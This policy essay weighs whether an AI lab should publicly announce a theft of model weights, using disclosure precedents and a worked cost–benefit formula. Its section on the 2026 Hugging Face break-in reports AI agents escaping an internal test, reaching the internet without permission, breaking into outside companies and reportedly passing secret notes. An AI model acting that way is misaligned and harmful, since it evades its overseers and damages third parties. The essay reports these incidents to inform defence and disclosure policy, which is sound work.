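| *For comparison: an announced weight theft* | An idea, and possibly a target in the laboratory | The stolen copy, with the hardware and skill to run it, or a way into a laboratory | Nothing can repair the stolen copy |
| 1. Tylenol | An idea, a simple method and an obvious target | Poison and access to a shop | Throwing away the capsules, and later better packaging |
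| 2. The PHP leak | A target, and soon a method | Some skill, but less once sample code appeared | A patch, within about a day |
| 3. Flaws already under hidden attack (Bilge and Dumitras) | A method and many targets | Very little, where attack code was public | Patches and antivirus updates, for those who installed them |
| 4. Other published flaws (Arora and colleagues, Mitra and Ransbotham, VulnCheck) | A target, and often a method | Anything from ready-made code to weeks of work | Usually a patch |

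The Tylenol poisonings come first because the people giving the warning were in such a similar situation. A dangerous product was out of its maker's control, the culprit was unknown, and almost anyone could have been the next victim. The analogy's main weakness is that the crime was easy to copy. Anyone who read about it in the 1982 newspapers could buy everything needed for a similar crime, but someone who learns of a stolen model still has to get hold of one. Someone who cares more about whether the attackers are similar, meaning professional criminals who follow security news, could reasonably put the PHP leak first.

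Thefts of government hacking tools and al-Zawahiri's message about biological weapons would both be better comparisons than the Tylenol case. The hacking tools are more like a stolen AI model, and al-Zawahiri's case is closer because the attacker received an idea without the means to carry it out.

In all four ranked cases, attackers received more practical help than a careful announcement of a theft would give them. Such an announcement would therefore probably be followed by a smaller increase in the number of attacks. But a small increase is less reassuring when one attack could kill thousands of people. If news of a stolen model led a single capable terrorist group to a copy, a researcher counting attacks might see no change until the group succeeded.

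## What the public and small defenders gain from being told

A public announcement protects people only if they hear it and can do something useful in response. What they can do depends mostly on what the stolen model is good at. People gain a lot from an announcement if the model is strong at hacking, and much less if it can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Protection against a hacking model

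Computer owners control much of their own protection against a hacking model. The simplest step is to install software updates sooner. Suppose vendors patch twelve serious flaws a year in the software a clinic uses. If the clinic takes 30 days to install each patch, its exposure adds up to 360 days a year, counting each flaw separately. If it takes 5 days, the total is 60. The difference matters more when an attacker has a model that can quickly work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs.

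Updates don't fix flaws that only the attacker knows about, and a stolen model might find many of them. Defenders therefore also need to limit the damage an intruder can do. Extortion gangs often encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. A clinic with a recent backup on a disconnected disk can restore its records without paying, although the gang may still threaten to publish what it copied. A water utility can take its pump controls off the public internet and make sure its staff can run the pumps by hand.

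None of these steps requires knowing who has the model or how the thief got in. They also work against ordinary criminals, so many organisations should have taken them already. News of a theft adds urgency and may help a technician persuade a manager to pay for a backup system.

### Protection against a biological one

The team that assembled horsepox bought its DNA from a commercial supplier, and a terrorist group might try to do the same with a more dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Once told of a theft, they could apply stricter checks and recheck recent orders. But a government could telephone the main suppliers within a day or two, so most of this protection does not require a public announcement. The exceptions are suppliers that the government does not know about or that ignore its warning.

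There are far more clinics, and they might see the first patients. If infections double every four days, health officials who recognise an outbreak eight days earlier will face a quarter as many cases, say 500 instead of 2,000. An alert could help doctors notice an outbreak sooner, but it would also produce false alarms, because many dangerous infections look like flu at first. A health agency could instead ask doctors to report unusual illnesses without explaining why.

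Ordinary people could do very little before an outbreak began, because they cannot get vaccinated against a disease that nobody has identified. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that even if an advanced model helped to develop a vaccine, development would take a long time, and many people would die in the meantime. A public announcement might frighten people without giving them any way to protect themselves.

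| Who | If the stolen model is strong at hacking | If it can help make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Town water utility | Take pump controls off the public internet; practise running them by hand | Very little |
| Clinic | Keep an offline backup; install updates within days | Report unusual clusters of illness quickly |
| Volunteer software project | Fix reported flaws sooner; check who is able to publish a new version | Nothing |
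| DNA supplier | The same as any other company | Check every order and customer more strictly |
| Household | Install updates; keep a backup; be wary of unexpected messages | Very little until an outbreak begins |

The model in the hypothetical theft can do both kinds of harm, so the case for telling the public about the theft rests mainly on the model's hacking ability.

### Who gets left out of a private briefing

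Officials who brief organisations in confidence have to limit how many they tell. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is about 18% if officials tell 200 organisations and more than 99.9% if they tell 10,000. If they tell only 200, they will probably choose large organisations, since a failure at one big power company would hurt more people than a failure at any single clinic.

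Officials may also have no practical way to brief small defenders. A large bank has a security chief whom officials know by name. At a small clinic, the person responsible for computers may be the practice manager, or a contractor who visits once a month. A volunteer software project may not be a legal entity, though thousands of companies may use its code.

Some small defenders can be protected without hearing about the theft. Their IT contractor may work for a company that officials have briefed, and most computers receive some security updates automatically. These routes work well for sending something specific, such as a patch, but less well for general advice, because a contractor who suddenly tells forty clinics to disconnect equipment will have to give a reason.

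Two thefts of hacking tools show how much difference telling the public can make. When their tools were stolen, the US National Security Agency (NSA) privately warned one company, while the security company FireEye told everyone.

### EternalBlue: a private warning and a patch

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to sell what it said were US government hacking tools, according to CRN's *FireEye Hacked By Nation-State Group Seeking Government Info*. The NSA had reportedly spent five years using one of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* relays a *Washington Post* report that NSA officials privately told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* adds that the agency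 chose not to inform the public.

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other tools on 14 April. On 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used a modified version of EternalBlue to spread between computers, lock their files and demand payment. It hit at least 150 countries and badly disrupted British hospitals. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* puts the number of infected computers at more than 300,000.

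The private warning gave Windows users a patch 31 days before anyone could download the tool and 59 days before WannaCry. If the NSA had described the flaw publicly before the patch existed, attackers could have started looking for it while nobody had a defence.

But many owners did not install the patch, partly because they did not know how important it was. To a hospital technician, it would have looked like one more monthly update. According to Goodin, the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to convey the severity of the flaw to anyone else. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official quoted in The Hill, made a similar complaint about the government's top officials.

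A louder warning would not have protected every computer. Some organisations ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, and Microsoft released a free patch for those only after the attack had begun. Others could not easily interrupt a service to restart its machines. Even WannaCry's enormous publicity did not reach everyone. Shen (2019), in *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool*, reports that many American public school systems, and apparently Baltimore's city government, had not heeded the patch warning.

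The government's silence is hardest to defend after 14 April. Attackers could already download the tool, so they would have learned almost nothing from an official warning, and defenders still had 28 days to install the patch before WannaCry struck. Fortune (2017) reported on 15 April that people were already asking whether the NSA had done enough to warn them. No one can say how many would have listened, but because WannaCry spread by itself, each extra patched computer would also have partly protected the computers around it.

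### FireEye: a public warning with countermeasures

In late November 2020 FireEye noticed an intruder in its network. Its investigators found that the intruder, probably working for a foreign intelligence service, had stolen the tools FireEye used to test customers' defences. The company announced the theft on 8 December.

FireEye (2020) said it did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them. With the announcement it released hundreds of countermeasures, free to anyone, that let security software recognise the tools, and it also published a list of the flaws organisations needed to patch. The chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said there were more than 300 countermeasures (SiliconANGLE, 2020). He told Congress the following February that the company had developed more than 500 (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*).

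FireEye built the countermeasures into its own products and shared them with partners, who did the same, so a clinic using one of those products could benefit without reading the announcement. The Department of Homeland Security also received the countermeasures. Releasing them publicly extended this protection to users of other security software and let any technician check a network directly with them.

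By the time Mandia testified, FireEye had seen no evidence that any attacker had used the stolen tools. This is a good outcome, but it does not prove that the announcement was responsible. The thief was interested in particular people and information, and may never have needed the tools. The tools also contained no zero-day exploits, and many were already public, so a thief had much less to gain from them than from EternalBlue.

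While looking for how the intruder had got in, FireEye's staff found malicious code hidden in updates to widely used software from another company, SolarWinds. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published instructions for detecting the code the next day. Dozens of organisations had suffered break-ins and thousands more were vulnerable. According to Mandia, the victims had no idea until the police or a business partner told them. FireEye found the code through its own investigation, not through the publicity about its stolen tools, but its second announcement reached organisations that might otherwise have kept running the compromised software.

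Even so, Mandia recommended that a small group of government agencies and security companies exchange warnings quickly and privately. He wanted the exchange to be confidential because fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price makes companies reluctant to share anything. FireEye's own shares fell by more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day of its announcement. He also asked the government to provide technical help to small organisations without security expertise. His proposal would get information to specialists sooner, but small organisations would still depend on somebody else to pass it on.

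### A list with an end and a list without one

FireEye could publish useful countermeasures because it knew which tools the thief had. In a simplified case, a stolen kit contains 20 tools, and the owner writes a detection rule for each. Anyone who installs all 20 rules can detect all of the tools. The thief may alter the tools to get past the rules, so the owner has to keep improving them, but it still knows roughly what it is trying to stop.

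Attackers can use a stolen model to write a new attack program for each victim, so a detection rule that recognises one program may miss the next. They can also use it to search for software flaws that nobody has found. The laboratory therefore cannot publish a complete list of patches, and a clinic that installs every existing patch is still not safe.

The laboratory can write part of the list, however, because it still has the original model. It could run the model on widely used software and report the flaws it finds to the software's makers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Suppose it found 60% of the flaws that the thief's copy would find. Once the makers had released patches, anyone who installed them would be protected against those flaws. The remaining 40% would include flaws in any software the laboratory had not thought to examine, such as a control program that only a few water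 utilities use.

The laboratory could do all this without announcing the theft, but the patches would then arrive as the EternalBlue patch did, with no sign that they were unusually important. Software makers could label them urgent, but owners already receive many patches with that label, most for flaws that nobody ever exploits.

### California's bulletin after Mythos

The response to the Mythos announcement shows what officials can do with a public warning that has no patch list. On 28 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced the model and a week after the news that members of a forum had got into it, the state of California issued a bulletin to public bodies and their partners. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) is six pages long and free for anyone to share. It names no particular flaw to repair. Instead, it divides its advice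 into three periods:

- Immediately, organisations should change default passwords, require a second proof of identity at login, secure remote access, and take administrative pages off the public internet where possible. They should also check that the right staff receive the state's alerts.
- Within 30 to 90 days, they should patch critical flaws faster, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move around easily, list the equipment and software they own, and examine their dependence on outside service providers.
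- In the longer term, they should improve their ability to detect and respond to attacks, and build resilience for organisations with few resources.

A small utility could take several of the immediate steps in an afternoon. They would make sense whether the attacker had a stolen copy of Mythos or a similar model, since they do not depend on how the attacker got the model.

California's bulletin cites Anthropic's own description of Mythos, two security companies and a Reuters report. If Anthropic had told only the federal government about the model, California might have had no basis for writing the bulletin. State officials can also reach local organisations that a national agency would probably overlook. A public announcement therefore does not have to reach every clinic and school directly if it reaches people whose job is to pass on such warnings.

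It is unclear how many organisations followed the advice. The centre acknowledges that public bodies patch slowly, partly because taking their systems offline can have serious consequences for the public. It also leaves help for organisations with few resources to the last of its three periods and gives no details. The bulletin is good evidence that a warning without a patch list can lead officials to give sensible, specific advice within weeks, but it provides no evidence that the advice made anyone safer.

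### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in while it still knew very little. The dates of the intrusion and the companies' first conversation come from Reuters' timeline, as relayed by Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity during testing, but staff decide that the test can continue |
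| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs in their own records that a model had escaped |
| About 20 July | The two companies speak for the first time |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

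When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not which model the agent used. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Even so, it advised users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts) and review recent activity.

It also advised other defenders to have an open-weight model ready before they need one. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. A confidential report to the government would probably not have reached the defenders who could use this advice.

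James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack. By the Reuters timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day or two of finding the signs in its records, so most of the delay seems to have come from failing to notice them rather than from withholding the news. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quotes the company's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

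It is less clear how much Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI work out what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that OpenAI did not know its models had hacked another company until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. These accounts can all be true if OpenAI found the escape itself but needed Hugging Face to tell it where the models had gone.

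The benefit to other victims is easier to trace. Anthropic began a review after OpenAI's announcement and in a day found three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

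Those two organisations found out because OpenAI had published a statement six days earlier about a different break-in at another company. Nobody could have listed them for a private briefing, because nobody knew they were victims. A private warning to Anthropic might have had the same effect.

A hospital that suffers an odd extortion attack has no particular reason to keep the evidence or send it to an AI laboratory. If the hospital knew that the weights of a hacking model had been stolen, it or its security company might do both, and the laboratory might recognise that its model had been used. Without an announcement, the laboratory must find every sign of misuse by itself or through the few organisations it has told.

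### What outside scrutiny adds

Arnold and Llerena argue that the public discussion of the break-in was valuable because most people with relevant expertise work outside government. Within days, academics, policy specialists, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were analysing the published facts and asking what was missing. Arnold and Llerena expect the later investigation to go much better as a result. They accept that information hazards are real, but want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

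One of the questions they collected was whether anyone had seen similar incidents beforehand that should have alerted OpenAI to the risk. According to the August technical report, there had been an alert on 27 June, and a team inside OpenAI had seen models reaching the internet without permission about a month before that. Other laboratories benefit from knowing this, but it is embarrassing enough that a company might prefer to leave it out.

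Public pressure may have helped persuade OpenAI to publish a fuller report. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported calls for a fuller account three days after OpenAI's first statement. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study. But OpenAI had already promised in its first statement to share more when its investigation was complete, so it might have published the same report even if nobody had asked.

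Other defenders acted before the report came out. The Cloud Security Alliance published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a guide for organisations that use AI agents, on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. On the same day, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence. Some of this was lobbying as well as public service. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, points out that many of the same companies had just urged the US government not to ban open-weight models.

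Scrutiny would probably achieve less after a theft of weights. Outsiders could learn a lot from the Hugging Face case because both companies published technical details, and the models responsible were back under OpenAI's control. A laboratory announcing a theft would have good reason to withhold the details experts most want, at least while the thief's way in still worked. Outsiders could still ask when the laboratory discovered the theft, whom it told, and what it has done since. The laboratory could answer those questions without revealing dangerous information, and officials who learned of the theft in confidence might not press as hard for answers.

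### Can a small organisation act on a vague warning?

A critic could accept all this and still doubt that the news would help a town water utility. The laboratory could tell the utility only that an unknown party has stolen a powerful hacking model and that the utility might be a target. Many organisations failed to install a named patch for EternalBlue, so it seems optimistic to expect a better response to a warning that doesn't identify a specific fix.

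The warning may not reach them either. On 31 July, Thailand's national response team published a notice for administrators about the OpenAI incident, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026). A counter on the page showed 191 views. More people may have received the notice in other ways, but posting it on an official web page evidently doesn't guarantee an audience.

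A public warning can protect more organisations than a private one even if nearly everybody ignores it. In an invented example, a confidential briefing has room for 200 of 10,000 small organisations. If 60% of those act on it, the briefing protects 120. If a public announcement reaches half of the 10,000 and only 4% of those take useful action, it protects 200. In this example, the announcement protects more organisations than the briefing as long as more than 2.4% of those it reaches (120 out of 5,000) take useful action.

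This counts all organisations equally, and the 200 in the briefing might well be the ones that matter most. Officials can also brief the most important organisations first and tell everyone else afterwards. The objection is a better reason to attach advice like California's to an announcement than to say nothing. An organisation that has not heard of the theft cannot act on it, and the advice would save a utility from having to work out for itself what a stolen model means for its pumps.

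### Do alarms wear out?

People who hear repeated warnings and see no harm may stop responding. Suppose that after each announcement, a fifth of the organisations still responding stop. The share that acts falls from 4% at the first announcement to 3.2% at the second, 2.6% at the third and 2% at the fourth. The fourth announcement would then protect fewer small organisations than the private briefing in the last example.

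A successful warning makes this worse because it can look like a false alarm. If clinics disconnect their equipment and a gang gives up, the clinics see only that they went to some trouble and no attack came.

Thefts of dangerous models would have to become fairly common before announcement fatigue became a serious problem. No laboratory has announced one so far, and the greater danger is that a first announcement would get lost among the constant warnings security staff receive about software flaws. Announcing every suspicious login as a possible theft would quickly use up people's attention, which is a reason to announce only confirmed or very likely thefts of dangerous models.

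How quickly people stop responding to a warning also depends on what they have to do about it. Nobody can recover the stolen copy, so the danger has no obvious end date, and a clinic cannot keep its staff on high alert for years. But it can buy a backup disk and take an old machine off the internet in the first week. The machine will stay disconnected after staff stop thinking about the warning, although somebody still has to keep making the backups.

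## Weighing the added attacks against the added protection

Anyone deciding whether to announce a theft has to estimate whether the news would cause more harm than it prevents. Researchers have modelled this trade-off for software flaws and AI research. They were not considering stolen models, but their variables apply fairly well to that case.

### Swire's two variables

In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, published a model to reconcile two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "there is no security through obscurity", a saying among programmers, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model, which has two variables. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers, mainly by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. The second is how much it helps defenders, by teaching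 them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A theft that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A state has stolen a hacking model whose abilities are already famous |
| Military | High | Low | A model that can help make biological weapons is on an obscure website |
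| Information sharing | High | High | A criminal is trying to sell a secret hacking model |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Newspapers have covered the theft for weeks |

The model favours disclosure in the open source case and secrecy in the military one. In the public domain case, the choice hardly matters. The information sharing case is harder to decide, and many thefts would probably fall under it.

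How much defenders gain also depends on how they are organised. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military setting, where defenders can reliably identify one another and a chain of command can put better defences in place. Disclosure does more good when there are many outside users, no way to tell only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to act. Clinics and town water utilities fit this description almost perfectly. The leading AI laboratories and the main DNA suppliers are closer to the military case, since a government can contact them directly.

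Swire also thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. His example, in an early draft called *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. Secrecy becomes less useful as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one, and share what they learn.

For a stolen model, this reasoning supports hiding the details of the laboratory's defences more than hiding the theft itself. Breaking into a leading laboratory is slow and risky, so few people attempt it, and hiding those details may keep working for some time. But a criminal with a hacking model can try thousands of clinics with little effort and learn from every failure, so keeping the clinics unaware of the theft does little to hide their weaknesses.

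Swire's critics objected that the model was too vague to use. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, complained that Swire had not defined what makes secrecy "effective" and that nobody could test the claims. A more sympathetic review, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), argued that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. It is also hard to know how well information travels in the criminal underground. Swire replied that he agreed attackers' learning is hard to estimate.

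Announcing that somebody is already exploiting a known software flaw raises the same problem as announcing a theft. Stewart and Cross (2013) reviewed many such cases and describe the news sometimes helping the public to defend itself and sometimes encouraging more attacks. Rating both effects "high" does not show which is larger.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break the two effects into smaller parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. Many of OpenAI's critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments would work for AI.

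In the paper's framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another ("counterfactual possession"), and whether they could understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it independently.

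The same two questions apply to defenders, as do three others: how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. The table compares a published software flaw with two kinds of stolen model on the main factors.

| Factor | Published software flaw | Stolen hacking model | Stolen model that helps make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
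| Would attackers have found out anyway? | Often | Quite likely, if the thief is selling it | Less likely, for groups with few criminal contacts |
| Could they use what they learned? | Often, if attack code is public | Only with a copy of the model | Only with a copy, materials and laboratory work |
| Would defenders have found out anyway? | Sometimes | Large organisations might; small ones probably not | Few would |
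| Does a good defence exist? | Usually a patch | A partial one | Very little before an outbreak |
| Is it easy to spread? | Yes, where updates are automatic | No, because each organisation has to act | DNA suppliers can act quickly; most others cannot |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People rely on familiar voices to identify callers, and it would be hard to make them stop.

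Only part of this pessimism applies to an announced theft. Defending against a stolen model is harder than installing a patch. But the publications that worried Shevlane and Dafoe could contain methods, code or the weights themselves, and a careful announcement would contain none of these. The news would help few attackers, because most of those who could use a stolen copy either have other ways of learning of the theft or could not reach the thief even if they knew.

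### A simple comparison

To go further, the comparison needs numbers, and it has to allow for the possibility that the theft becomes known even if the laboratory keeps quiet. It has five terms:

- *B* is the harm that announcing now would prevent, because people who hear the news protect themselves.
- *C* is the harm that the news would add, through extra attempts to obtain a dangerous model and through side effects such as fake copies that contain malware.
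- *q* is the chance that the theft would become public anyway.
- *E* is the part of *B* that people would lose by hearing the news late.
- *K* is the extra harm when a concealed theft leaks. For example, criminals may hear of it before clinics do, no official advice is ready, and people may trust the laboratory's next warning less.

The terms can measure money, lives or anything else, as long as they all use the same unit. Here one unit is $10 million of damage.

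| | The theft would have stayed secret (chance 1 − *q*) | The theft would have leaked (chance *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Result of announcing now | *B* − *C* | *B* − *C* |
| Result of silence | 0 | *B* − *E* − *C* − *K* |
| Advantage of announcing | *B* − *C* | *E* + *K* |

Weighting each advantage by its chance gives the expected gain from announcing now:

(1 − *q*)(*B* − *C*) + *q*(*E* + *K*)

Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 16, *E* = 4 and *K* = 2. These values are invented and were chosen to favour silence. With them, the news adds more harm than it prevents.

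| Chance of a leak (*q*) | Calculation | Gain from announcing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 6 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 6 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 6 | +2.4 |

A laboratory that expects to keep the secret should stay silent on these figures, and one that expects a leak should announce. The general break-even point, when *C* is larger than *B*, is

*q* = (*C* − *B*) / (*C* − *B* + *E* + *K*)

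If *B* is larger than *C*, announcing is better whatever the chance of a leak. The fifth premise of the argument for silence, that the added harm would exceed the harm people could prevent, is true in this example, yet announcing is still better when the chance of a leak is 70%. Anyone who argues for silence therefore also has to show that the theft will probably stay secret.

The formula assumes that if the news leaks, *C* is suffered either way, so silence only postpones it. This undervalues silence if the delay helps. The laboratory might repair its security before the leak, or other models might overtake the stolen one. If waiting reduces *C* by an amount *D*, the second term becomes *q*(*E* + *K* − *D*). With *D* = 3, the gain from announcing at a 70% chance of a leak falls from 2.4 to 0.3. With *D* = 6, announcing is worse than silence unless a leak is certain.

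### How concealed thefts come out

Some companies have tried to keep a theft quiet and failed. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and told neither the victims nor the authorities. A new chief executive disclosed the theft about a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

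OpenAI also kept a break-in private, though nobody is known to have copied any weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The company told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

These two secrets each lasted a year or more, but they are weak evidence about *q* because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. The alternative is to estimate the probability of each way a theft could become known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee talks, 30% that the thief boasts or is caught selling the model, and 20% that investigators trace an attack back to it. If these are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, so *q* is also about 50%.

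A confidential briefing makes a leak more likely, but it also protects some people without an announcement. In an earlier example, telling 200 organisations brought an 18% chance of a leak, which would raise *q* from 50% to about 59%. If the briefing secures 4 of the 10 units of protection, an announcement can add only the other 6, and *E* shrinks proportionally, to 2.4. The break-even chance of a leak then rises from 50% to about 69%. On these figures, a laboratory that had briefed the 200 organisations would do better not to announce, because 59% is below the new break-even point.

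Swire describes a limit to this approach. If Microsoft tried to tell only authorised technicians about a flaw in its email program, it would have to inform thousands or even millions of people, and the secret would probably reach hackers anyway. Trying to prevent the leak might cost a lot and achieve little. A briefing large enough to reach every clinic would have the same problem.

### Three places the copy might be

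*C* is easier to estimate in pieces. Its main part is

extra people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

The value of 16 could represent 40 extra people who try to get the model because of the news, each with a 2% chance of success, and 20 units of harm ($200 million) from each success. In the table, these figures and the chance of a leak vary with who has the copy, while *B*, *E* and *K* stay at 10, 4 and 2.

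| Where the copy is | Extra people who try | Chance that each succeeds | Harm from each success | *C* | *q* | Gain from announcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a state | 40 | 0.05% | 20 | 0.4 | 10% | +9.2 |
| With a criminal who is trying to sell it | 40 | 2% | 20 | 16 | 50% | 0 |
| Online, but little noticed | 100 | 10% | 5 | 50 | 80% | −3.2 |

Announcing looks best when a state has the copy, because hardly anyone else could get it from the state. The benefit might be smaller than the value in the table if the state wants to spy on a few targets and has no interest in clinics. But even with *B* at 2 and *E* at 1, announcing would gain 1.7.

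The state example leaves out people who might respond to the news by attacking the laboratory. Suppose the announcement attracts two gangs before the laboratory has fixed the original weakness, and each has a 32% chance of stealing another copy, as in the earlier example of an unrepaired laboratory. That adds 12.8 to *C* and turns the gain of 9.2 into a loss of 2.3. If the laboratory fixes the weakness before the announcement and both gangs stay away, the gain returns.

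The result for a criminal seller depends heavily on each buyer's chance of success, which is difficult to estimate. If the chance of success is 1% instead of 2%, *C* falls to 8, which is less than *B*, so announcing is better whatever the chance of a leak. If it is 4%, *C* rises to 32, and announcing is better only if the chance of a leak is above about 79%. The measured responses to software warnings can't narrow this range much, because most were attempts by people who already had what they needed.

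A copy that is online but little noticed produces the largest *C*, even though each person who downloads it does less harm on average. Announcing is better if the chance of a leak is above about 87%, which is plausible for a file that anyone can find. But the assumption about *C* is also weakest in this case, because a few days of silence might let the laboratory get the file removed before many people have downloaded it. If that would cut the later harm from 50 to 30, announcing immediately would be worse than waiting, however likely a leak is.

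### Where the averages mislead

An average can hide a very small chance of a catastrophe. A pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage would count as a million units. If an announcement raised the chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, it would add 10 to *C* and turn the gain of 2.4 at a 70% chance of a leak into a loss of 0.6. If it raised the chance by 1 in a million, it would add only 1 and announcing would still be better, but nobody can tell these two probabilities apart.

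The same uncertainty affects *B*, because the thief might also cause a pandemic and an announcement might make that less likely. People who object to giving terrorists ideas sometimes make the mistake of counting this remote catastrophe only as a risk of announcing. Still, the added risk and the added protection may not cancel out, because private warnings can provide most of the protection against biological weapons, while an announcement could attract a new attacker.

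It therefore makes sense to do the calculation separately for hacking and for biological weapons, so that a good result for the first doesn't hide a bad result for the second. Some people would also give a catastrophe more weight than its average cost, since a society can recover from many $100 million losses but perhaps not from one vast loss. The formula can't be used to decide whether they are right, but they can use larger values for both *B* and *C*.

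The chance of a leak is also unknown. If a laboratory can only estimate it at between 20% and 70%, the gain from announcing is between −3.6 and +2.4. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average chance of a leak is 45% and announcing has an expected loss of 0.6, which is too close to zero to justify much confidence that staying silent is better.

*q* is also not independent of the other terms. A theft is most likely to leak when the thief sells the model or uses it widely, which is also when clinics most need a warning. If so, *B* is larger when a leak is likely, and a calculation that uses a single average value of *B* will favor silence too much in those cases and too little in others.

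Shevlane and Dafoe would probably object to some uses of *q*. They don't think researchers should excuse a risky publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They would have each researcher ask what the whole field should do. This is a good objection if the expected leak would come from another responsible party who reasons the same way. If officials and suppliers each announced a theft because they expected the other to, they would cause the leak they expected. The objection is weaker if the leak would come from the thief, who is not trying to follow a rule that would be good for everyone.

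Gains and losses may also fall on different people. *B* might consist of 1,000 clinics that each avoid $100,000 of damage, while *C* consists of a few hospitals that together suffer $160 million because a new gang bought the model. Adding these up offsets the hospitals' loss with the clinics' gain, even though the hospitals receive none of it. Silence has a similar fault, because it protects the hospitals by leaving the clinics exposed without their consent. Announcing has the advantage that the hospitals would at least hear the warning and could prepare, whereas silence gives nobody that chance.

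The calculation also covers only one theft. If laboratories had to announce every theft, they would have more reason to prevent the next one. Swire counts this kind of incentive as a separate, long-term benefit of openness, because the threat of exposure gives a system's owner a reason to improve it. This benefit could be larger than anything in the formula, but it comes almost entirely from a general rule rather than from a single announcement.

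### The company's own sum

A laboratory that has lost its weights knows the most about the theft, so it is the obvious choice to estimate these numbers, but it also has a lot to lose from an announcement. Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, makes this point about security failures in general. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he writes that if a company is hacked and the public never finds out, its users and national security may suffer while the company faces no direct consequences.

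Swire developed a similar idea in a second model, which separates an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A laboratory can have both motives at once, and an outsider who hears "attention hazard" cannot tell which one led it to keep a theft secret.

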